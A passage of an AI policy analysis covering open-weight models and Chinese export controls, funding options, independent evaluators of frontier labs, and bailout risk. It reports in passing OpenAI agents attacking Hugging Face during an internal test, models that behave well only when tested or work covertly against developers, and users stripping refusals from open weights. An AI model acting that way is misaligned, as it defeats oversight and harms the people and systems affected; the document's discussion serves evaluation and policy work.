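Companies can also stop publishing their models when their interests change, and some have begun to hold back their best ones. According to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Meta called one powerful new model "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form, though it did publish the much smaller Muse Glimmer. In November 2026, Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, had released its latest flagship without weights. Singh writes that the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also raised doubts about Nvidia's commitment to open models.

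National AI projects are exposed to developers' decisions about whether to keep publishing open models. Consensus Drift counts six that built their models wholly or partly on those of France's Mistral, including projects in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. If Mistral stopped publishing, they would keep the models they had already downloaded but would have to find another base for their next one.

### How far behind open models are

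Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into an index of capability. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months.

The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that also holds for Epoch's index, the lag is nearly eight months. All these estimates cover only released models, so they leave out any lead that closed developers have in unreleased ones.

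The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The same month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the newer Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that it performed well below the newest closed models, though The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was the strongest open-weight model on these tasks so far.

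China's share of the market depends on what one counts:

| Measure | Period | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of open-weight models from Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Text processed through OpenRouter, open and closed models | Week to 3 December 2026 | 73% | 19% |
| Visits to Chinese and American AI websites | August 2025 | Under 10% | Over 90% |
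| Downloads of AI apps | Third quarter of 2026 | Not reported | 81% |

The first row comes from the Manhattan Institute and the others from UA.News. OpenRouter's users can switch easily between models, so cheap models do especially well there. The Atlantic Council's *AI innovation* overlooks this when it uses OpenRouter's data to say that Chinese open models reached 30 per cent of global AI use in 2025. Most of the public uses American apps, but Chinese companies lead among developers who choose and run models themselves, the people a government would rely on to build a fallback.

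### Whether Chinese models are enough

Open models can help users whose usual supplier won't. In July 2026, Hugging Face asked leading American models to help analyse an attack on it by OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. It finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own servers. Open models are also good enough for much ordinary business. Revolut, a European online bank, moved 2,000 engineers from American coding tools to Chinese open-weight models and says its coding costs fell by 90 per cent, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*.

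If a hospital can download a free model that does what it needs, taxpayers have little reason to fund another. But CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europeans would only replace one dependency with another if they adopted Chinese models uncritically. The new dependency is milder because Beijing can't recall copies that hospitals already have, but it can stop Chinese developers from releasing their next model abroad.

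In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed requiring export licences for the weights of certain models. According to the law firm Akin's briefing *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the rule would cover models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank among the world's ten best in certain capabilities. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open releases might qualify for automatic approval. Since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting any technology on the list. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account linked to Chinese state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so for open releases.

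Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, takes this to mean that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, though it isn't doing so. Webster (2026) had already noted, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that President Xi Jinping called in a July speech both for openness and for AI to remain secure and controllable.

If the supply of new open models stopped, a government would have some time to replace it. Existing open models would fall one month further behind the frontier each month. If open models are now four months behind and a service can use a model that is up to *L* months behind, the government has *L* − 4 months to prepare a replacement. For a hospital that can tolerate a two-year lag, that is 20 months, which is long enough to train a model if the staff and computers are already in place. For a network defense team that can tolerate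 only a six-month lag, it is two months.

The content of Chinese models is a separate problem. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Qwen has no information about Tiananmen Square. The Manhattan Institute cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did, even when users ran them on their own machines. It also cites a test by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that mentioning topics such as Tibet made one DeepSeek model up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe flaws. The Manhattan Institute wants American models to replace Chinese ones, but the findings it cites come from others. It acknowledges that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor.

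Some problems with open models are easy to correct. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer questions Beijing censors. Hidden flaws in code are harder to remove because nobody knows where to look.

Abundant Chinese models therefore meet much of a state's duty to keep ordinary services running, as long as new ones are released. They do much less for the interest in independent information, because one government's censorship affects them all. They also make it riskier for a state to have no capacity of its own. A government that lets its hospitals build on Qwen knows that a Chinese ministry may decide whether a successor is released, and it would be partly to blame if it had prepared nothing. At that point it owes a tested copy of the model and people who can retrain it, which cost far less than a new frontier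 model.

### Three ways to secure the supply

A government that wants more than a stored copy can guarantee a result, pay a fixed sum, or offer developers something they want in return for releases.

*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper for Germany's Bertelsmann Foundation, proposes that governments guarantee that at least one fully open model exists with capabilities approaching those of the best proprietary systems. Governments would combine this "capstone model" with smaller specialised ones, give fully open projects access to public computing power, and set up institutions to coordinate the work. The aim is not to copy the commercial laboratories. Under such a guarantee, a government could wait for somebody else to publish a suitable model and pay for one only if nobody does.

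Guaranteeing a model "approaching" the frontier would become more expensive as the frontier advances. Suppose "approaching" means trained with a tenth of the computing power used for a leading model. If training a leading model costs $3.8 billion in 2026 and that cost triples each year, the guaranteed model would cost $380 million in 2026 and $3.4 billion in 2028. Governments should instead define the guarantee in months behind the frontier and set the number by what public services need. Because imitating older models is cheap, a target of 18 months could be affordable even if a target of four months is not.

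Switzerland and the United States have chosen to pay fixed sums. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus, a fully open model with versions of up to 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion *tokens*, or fragments of words, in more than 1,000 languages. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the largest version needed roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. At $2 per chip-hour, that computation would cost about $9 million, excluding salaries and trial runs. In its developers' tests, Apertus roughly matched a Llama model of the same size on general language tasks but was weaker at mathematics and programming. Meta had published the Llama model more than a year earlier.

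In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation awarded the Allen Institute for AI $75 million over five years to build fully open models for scientists, and Nvidia added $77 million. The combined funding is about $30 million a year, or 0.6 per cent of what a frontier developer spends in the invented market. In the institute's own tests, the OLMo model it released that November performed nearly as well as a Qwen model of the same size released seven months earlier.

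Direct funding has produced good models for very little money, but they are well behind the frontier and few people use them. Tan and colleagues report that in May 2025 one small Llama model had six million downloads a month, while a comparable OLMo model had 29,000. Popularity is a poor test of these projects, though, because their main advantage is that scientists can trace a model's mistakes to the text it learned from, and one published result like this can help every developer. A grant programme should promise this kind of research rather than a rival to Claude. Nvidia's share of the American award also shows that a fully open model may still depend on one company's hardware.

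The Manhattan Institute proposed the third approach in October 2026, and it would need almost no public money. The leading laboratories want an antitrust exemption, and under this proposal any developer that used it would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. American releases are now voluntary and irregular, and a schedule would let users plan around them.

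Developers are reluctant to publish partly because they fear *distillation*, in which a rival trains its own model to imitate theirs. The Manhattan Institute concedes that a release must be strong enough to beat Chinese models, safe enough to publish and no threat to the developer's intellectual property, and that few models may meet all three conditions. Timing makes this harder. If Chinese models trail the frontier by four months, a year-old American model would often be worse than what people can already download, but a developer won't willingly give away a model it launched three months ago.

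The law would also have to specify what happens when a model fails its risk evaluation. If the developer keeps the exemption and publishes nothing, it benefits from the failure. Congress could require it to publish an older or less capable model instead. The law would then need a minimum standard of capability, or developers could meet the schedule with models too weak to be useful.

| Approach | What the state gives | What the public gets | Main weakness |
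|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | As much money as the target requires | At least one fully open model near the frontier | The cost may keep rising |
| Fixed grants | A limited sum or time on public computers | Fully open models for research and smaller languages | The models are well behind the frontier |
| Exemption for releases | Legal permission to cooperate | Regular open-weight models from leading developers | Competition may weaken, and developers may publish little of value |

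For most countries, fixed grants are the best place to start. They pay for things that companies neglect, their cost is capped, and they train the people a government would need if foreign releases stopped. The exchange suits only a country with frontier developers. It is worth trying if Congress is going to grant an exemption anyway, but a few open models would be a poor reason to weaken antitrust law.

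### Weights that cannot be recalled

Public support for open models near the frontier could also help criminals. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that developers cannot revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse after releasing a model's weights, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports. Users can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing dangerous requests, sometimes within minutes. CrowdStrike researchers said in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson.

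The companies behind the July letter accept that they cannot control weights after release, but they argue that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need models of comparable ability (Microsoft, 2026). Hugging Face's experience supports this argument. But a closed developer could also have helped by giving verified defenders access to a less restricted model. Open weights are most valuable to defenders when that access is unavailable or arrives too slowly.

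Defenders of open release also argue that a new model should be judged by its *marginal risk*, the harm it adds to what people could already do with existing models, search engines and books. This is a good argument for most models. If criminals can already download five models that write convincing phishing emails, a sixth changes very little. The argument is much weaker for the most capable open model yet, because nothing as capable is already available to download. People who want public money to keep an open model near the frontier may be asking for such a model, unless Chinese companies have already released one as capable.

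Delaying the release of an open model can help, because defenders can use the closed version to find and repair flaws first. Suppose they repair half of the remaining flaws every three months. After four months, 40 per cent are left, and after a year, 6 per cent. A year's delay would therefore be much safer than the present lag. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's worry that the shrinking lag leaves defenders less time. A delay by American developers gives defenders more time only if Chinese developers also wait. It also does little about dangers that can't be addressed quickly. A software company can send out a fix in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer.

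Others would make release depend on tests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers, in which a careful risk assessment determines how openly a developer may release a model. In August 2026, the US government instead left open-weight models out of its voluntary testing programme. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the decision, arguing that one testing process can't suit both open and closed models. Tech Policy Press' *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models* disputes this and discusses the common complaint that testing safeguards is pointless if users can remove them. The obvious solution is to test the model with its safeguards removed, and after experts have tried to retrain it to cause harm. These tests still can't cover tools invented later, so a model that barely passes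 should stay closed.

Some Chinese developers now try to remove dangerous abilities instead of relying on refusals. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Users may be able to train some of these abilities back in, but that should take more skill than removing refusals.

All these replies fail at roughly the same level of capability. Suppose a model without safeguards would let people with little training cause mass deaths, or let a small group disable essential services faster than defenders could respond. If no such model is already available, the marginal risk of releasing one is enormous. A delay doesn't help if building the defence would take years, and testing would only confirm that the developer shouldn't publish the model. No government should fund or require its release,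 however much that would add to competition. China's government promotes open models, but its draft rules would set a similar limit by banning exports of AI-driven malicious-code technology that can attack critical infrastructure.

The limit may soon affect policy. If AISI's lag of four to seven months holds, open models will match the hacking ability of late 2026's best closed models by the middle of 2027. *The open weight paradox* quotes the US Commerce Department's judgement in January 2025 that the benefits of publishing open weights "currently outweigh" the risks. In November 2026 the department formally rescinded the rule containing that judgement (Legal 500, *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips*, 2026). A government that funds open models should weigh the benefits against the risks again for each new model and be ready to limit its support to less capable ones.

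The official dealing with the failing developer can apply the same test. If she pays to keep its models running while the hospitals switch, she could ask the company to publish the weights in return. The hospitals could then keep the models for as long as they needed them, and other organisations could build on them. Creditors would object, because nobody will pay much for weights that anyone can download, so she might have to compensate them. If the models are too dangerous to publish, she can ask for a licence that lets the hospitals run them on their own secure machines.

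## Supporting independent evaluators

Before a government funds a developer or an open model, it needs to know how dangerous the models are, but most of the people with that knowledge work for the companies that built them. Fist, Khan and colleagues point out in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that much of the best information about how companies use AI to automate their own research stays inside those companies, and that the law requires them to disclose little of it.

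### Why too little testing happens

Suppose an evaluator could spend $2 million developing a way to detect models that behave well only during tests. Once published, the method would save each of four developers $700,000 and benefit the public much more. No developer would spend $2 million to save $700,000. A developer could buy tests and keep the results private, but then the public would learn nothing from them.

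Evaluators need access as well as money. Anyone with an account can test a released model until the developer closes the account, but access to unreleased models, training records and staff requires the developer's agreement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion because it does this kind of work inside companies. But the attack did happen during an internal test, before outsiders would normally have seen the model.

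An evaluator that depends on the developer for money or access has a reason to please it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to have an environmental audit every year. The factories chose and paid their auditors. Under the system's formal safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

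Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed the rules there for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
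- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. Under the new ones, that share was 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, lower. The old system was especially inaccurate for particulates. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit when 59 per cent actually did.

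Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which had the strongest incentive to cut pollution because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

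Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They think the changes depend on one another, because a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat visits, and an auditor could still win business by being known as lenient if assignment weren't random.

A simple condition shows why. Let *V* be the business an auditor would lose by reporting an unwelcome truth, *q* the chance that somebody repeats its work, and *L* what it would lose if caught lying. An auditor that cares only about money lies when

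*V* > *qL*.

With a 20 per cent chance of a repeat visit, the penalty has to be at least five times the value of the business at stake. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them centrally reduces that value almost to nothing, so a modest penalty is enough.

### What carries over to AI

If Anthropic's reported $1 billion deal with Accenture is spread evenly over five years, it is worth $200 million a year to Accenture, or about 0.3 per cent of its revenue. Even with so small a share at stake, Accenture might not put its reputation ahead of the client. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, approved Enron's misleading accounts before the company collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, which was only about 0.6 per cent of Andersen's revenue, but the client was worth far more than that to the partners who handled it. Anthropic's *An update on independent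 evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. The Enron case suggests applying that test to the team doing the work as well as to its parent company.

The Gujarat plants knew their audit dates in advance, so they could run their filters harder on the day. AI evaluators face a similar problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use.

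Other parts of the Gujarat experiment are much harder to copy. The second team measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. Two careful, honest teams could therefore disagree. If a government paid evaluators for agreeing with a second team, it would penalise the first evaluator to notice something new. It could instead check whether an evaluator ran the tests it described and whether others get the same results from the same data.

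Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas only a few organisations can examine a frontier developer. Perhaps just one or two can judge a particular danger, such as biological weapons, so a lottery would often choose the wrong one. A public body could pick a suitable evaluator itself, which would still take the choice away from the developer.

The fall in emissions depended on a regulator that punished the worst polluters. Apollo makes a related point about AI in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026): the presence of evaluators may make little difference if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

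### Who could pay

Britain's AISI began in 2023 with £100 million in government funding. It can test any open-weight model without asking permission, but it has no legal power to demand an unreleased one, so it relies on voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, does too. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. Government institutes can handle classified information and don't need clients, but a minister may dislike a critical report on a company the government is trying to promote.

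Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations. METR takes no pay from developers for its evaluations but accepts free access to their models. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. This is a good sign, but it is only one case, and Anthropic could have decided otherwise. Critics of METR's funding have also pointed out that donors have their own interests.

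Contractors paid by developers will probably do most of the routine testing. They can start quickly and already have access, and a developer that wants to fix its faults has good reason to hire them. The public shouldn't treat their reports as independent verdicts, for the same reasons the Gujarat regulator learned to ignore its audits.

A levy would take money from developers without letting them choose who receives it. At the rate OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in late 2026, a levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue on those two alone would raise $108 million a year. If four developers each had 30 outside evaluators, and each evaluator cost $500,000 a year including computing and security, the total would be $60 million a year. Covering one developer's loss in the invented market for a single year would cost $1 billion, enough to fund these evaluators for more than 16 years. A newcomer with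 no sales would pay nothing under the levy.

A levy may still make evaluators dependent on the industry as a whole. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their medicines since 1992, and in return the regulator accepted deadlines. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. An AI levy should therefore not come with a promise of quick evaluation. OpenAI's proposal to let developers release a model if the government misses its deadline would create similar pressure to rush.

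Legal protection for outside researchers would cost the government almost nothing. Many developers' terms of service prohibit attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, so a researcher who tries may lose her account or face a lawsuit. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers promise not to sue or suspend people who do such research in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but that policy doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account. A statute could prevent this, as long as it excluded anyone who damaged other people's systems or published a dangerous flaw before the developer could fix it. It would help only with models that outsiders can already use.

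### Working inside the companies

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had made these arrangements under their September promises to give evaluators employee-like access:

| Evaluator | Developer | Work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff assess risks with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of a risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic has to approve publication |
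| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff study for four months whether models work covertly against their developer | Restricted contact with employees |
| METR | OpenAI | Study of misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run | First phase covers one training run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Review of internal alignment tests | Lasts six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

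METR's arrangement with Anthropic has the best terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a reprint of a Reuters story, reports that METR can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged documents and the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. If Anthropic insists on a redaction, METR can object publicly without revealing the redacted information. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both developers sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, so these terms were not guaranteed, and a less well-known evaluator might have had to accept worse ones.

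OpenAI's terms for evaluators are narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

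Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another of Apollo's conditions, which bars it from publishing something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz thinks all four choices are good but that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, and that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Even if Goodfire declined, an evaluator that a developer might buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

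These teams are also very small. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* would rather have six people than none, but he says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and contrasts them with the resident teams that examine large banks.

### What companies may keep secret

A separate METR project at Anthropic shows how hard secrecy can be to handle. Between August and October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the rate had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, although they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration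 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. This argument is serious because, if racing is dangerous, a report that helps rivals go faster may do more harm than good.

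However, developers can withhold evidence from rivals and still show it to someone other than METR. Anthropic could show the unredacted evidence to AISI or CAISI under a duty of secrecy, and the institute could publish only whether it agreed with METR's conclusions. A neutral official with the right clearance could settle disputes over redactions, so the developer doesn't decide alone what counts as a secret. Most reports may not need this. METR's study of the risk that AI agents inside four companies could escape control, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, had no redactions that mattered to its conclusions except those it disclosed.

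### Demand without independence

New laws and agreements will give evaluators more work. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. A California measure, AB 1405, provides for a public register of AI auditors. OpenAI counts its four evaluators towards the outside assessments it promised in the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

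Gujarat already had compulsory audits and certified auditors when auditors falsely passed factories in 29 per cent of audits. A mandate creates demand for audits and a register shows who offers them, but neither makes auditors independent if developers still choose and pay them. The mandate may even make things worse, because a developer that has to buy an audit but doesn't want bad news will look for the cheapest lenient one. The accord is even weaker because it is voluntary and the companies choose their own examiners.

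The Decoder reports that in June 2026 Dario Amodei called for the law to go further, with compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and an agency that could block dangerous models, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can block unsafe aircraft. The FAA's example is also a warning, because it let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

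Legislators could combine the existing measures into a better system. A regulator could choose auditors from a register like California's, pay them from a levy, and receive their reports at the same time as the developer does. A developer could object to an auditor that worked for a competitor, but it couldn't dismiss an auditor partway through an audit or commission three audits and publish only the most favorable. To stop auditors from going easy on a future employer, the law could also make them wait a year or two before taking a job at a company they had audited.

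### One evaluator or several

The incidents of 2026 are a first test of what outside scrutiny adds. After the attack on Hugging Face, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published reports on how OpenAI's agents had behaved, so the public did not have to rely on the company's account alone. But they investigated only after the damage was done, and they depended on OpenAI's cooperation. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If he is right, a state with the power to demand documents can find out much more than evaluators who need the company's permission.

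The test incidents at Meta and Google involved the same contractor, Irregular, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses. This shows that developers can share an evaluator, as they share a cloud provider or a chipmaker, in which case one mistake in how the evaluator sets up its tests can affect them all. The overlap alone doesn't show that Irregular was at fault. When a test goes wrong, someone other than whoever set it up should also investigate.

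Suppose an evaluator misses a dangerous fault 40 per cent of the time, and half of those misses come from a blind spot that all evaluators share, while the rest are independent. A second evaluator lowers the chance that everyone misses the fault from 40 per cent to 25. A third lowers it only to 21, and adding more can never bring it below 20. So a second evaluator helps a lot, but after that it's more useful to find one with different methods. METR's results show how much methods matter. Its best estimate was that Anthropic's scores on one capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

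The case for several evaluators is also stronger than the case for several developers, because an additional evaluator does not train a frontier model that could escape. Its staff could leak a developer's secrets, though, which is a good reason to require them to work on the developer's premises and machines.

Evaluators do not all need to run every test. One organisation can run the same basic tests at all the developers, as METR did at four in early 2026, which makes the results easier to compare. A second team can concentrate on the few questions where a mistake could be catastrophic. Assigning a second team of ten to each developer would add $20 million a year to the $60 million programme.

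Finding those 40 people may be harder than paying them. METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and developers can afford to outbid it for staff. If a government quickly doubled the money for evaluation, much of the increase might go into higher salaries for the same few experts. The government should start by paying for training posts at universities and at AISI or CAISI, and by lending its own specialists to evaluators for a year or two. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, which leaves time to train some of the people they will need.

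## Preventing bailouts, favouritism and political control

A government that tries to keep several developers in business can end up protecting the ones it already has. Suppose it offers computing grants to "qualified" developers that have trained a frontier model and passed a security review. Only the four existing companies qualify. Officials meet the companies' managers every month, and the officials' reputations come to depend on how the companies do. When one of the four runs short of cash, the officials who chose it argue for a loan. Banks notice and start lending to all four on easier terms than a newcomer can get. The programme has made entry harder, although everyone involved may have acted honestly.

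Support for plurality may be turning into protection for particular companies if no newcomer has won anything after two rounds of awards, or if officials relax the conditions whenever a recipient misses them. The arguments for support also change when this happens. Scherer finds that governments usually justify bailouts by the company's importance and its worthiness, for example as the innocent victim of an outside shock. An official defending plurality should be able to name the alternatives people would lose if the company failed.

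A bailout may be hard to recognise. Scherer uses the legal scholar Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as share purchases and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as relief from taxes or other legal obligations. Counting only loans would miss a tax credit designed around one company's data centres.

### The backstop dispute

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the federal government might backstop investment in AI infrastructure. She described a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen", as quoted in Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025). Lenders charge less when the government covers their losses, so a guarantee could have let OpenAI borrow more cheaply to pay for chips. After an angry reaction online, Friar said she had meant only that the private sector and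 government should both play their part in building industrial capacity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres.

David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, writing that the United States had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, "others will take its place". Later that month he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth, that a reversal would risk a recession, and that "We can't afford to go backwards." Scherer treats the later post as an early hint of a bailout request. Sacks had not offered any money, but a lender could reasonably conclude that a government with this view would try to prevent a collapse.

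### A downturn that hits everyone

Sacks's reply is convincing when a developer fails through its own mistakes, because its customers can switch to rivals, as many did when Anthropic overtook OpenAI, and those rivals can hire its staff. The reply is much weaker if all the developers run short of money for the same reason.

To examine how that could happen, the International Monetary Fund reviewed 14 "circular" deals since 2023, in which companies invested in AI firms that promised to buy the investors' products (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). The deals involved about $300 billion in equity, $650 billion in debt and $1.4 trillion in promised purchases.

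Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, guarantees $10 billion of its debt and receives orders for $40 billion of computing power. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses its investment, has to repay the lenders and loses the orders. Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, reports that Wu calls the danger from such deals a "triple whammy". After these losses, the cloud company has less to invest in other developers, which may have been counting on it to pay for their next models.

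These links have become more dangerous since Sacks wrote. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, thought a correction need not spread through the financial system because investors were funding the boom mainly with equity. Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish news report, contrasts this with the Fund's warnings a year later. By then the largest cloud companies accounted for 10 per cent of the world's new investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1 per cent in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. About $320 billion of the debt in the 14 deals was on the side of the financially weaker AI firms that received the investments. But Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* points out that the IMF does not predict an inevitable crisis.

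A general downturn would probably leave fewer independent developers. In the invented market, if customers' spending halves, there is enough revenue for only three developers instead of four, unless the survivors also spend less on training. Developers with rich parent companies would be the most likely to survive. Other firms might well replace the failed developer's products, as Sacks expects, without restoring the number of independent suppliers.

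The history of railways supports that concern. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes how seven financial groups came to control two-thirds of American railway mileage in the decades after the Panic of 1873. The tracks stayed useful for decades, though, as did the fibre-optic cable left over from the telecoms bust of the early 2000s. He estimates that AI chips last one to three years, so a newcomer could not build much with what an AI bust left behind, and only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta could keep buying replacements.

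That may exaggerate the giants' strength. Three of the four already had negative cash flow in late 2026, so they might have to cut back too. A bust would also leave behind trained models, which don't wear out. Kshirsagar suggests that open-weight models could play the role that cheap fibre did after the telecoms bust, but only if somebody publishes the weights.

### Moral hazard and implied guarantees

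*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose a developer wants to borrow $20 billion for a training run that has a 50 per cent chance of earning $30 billion and otherwise earns nothing. The run loses $5 billion on average. No lender would fund it without outside support, because the lender would need $40 billion back from a successful run to break even, and the run would earn only $30 billion.

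If the government guarantees the loan, lenders have no reason to refuse. Ignoring interest, the developer's shareholders gain $10 billion half the time and lose nothing otherwise, an average gain of $5 billion. Taxpayers pay $20 billion half the time, an average cost of $10 billion. The guarantee therefore makes the project profitable for the people who decide whether to start it, even though it should never have started.

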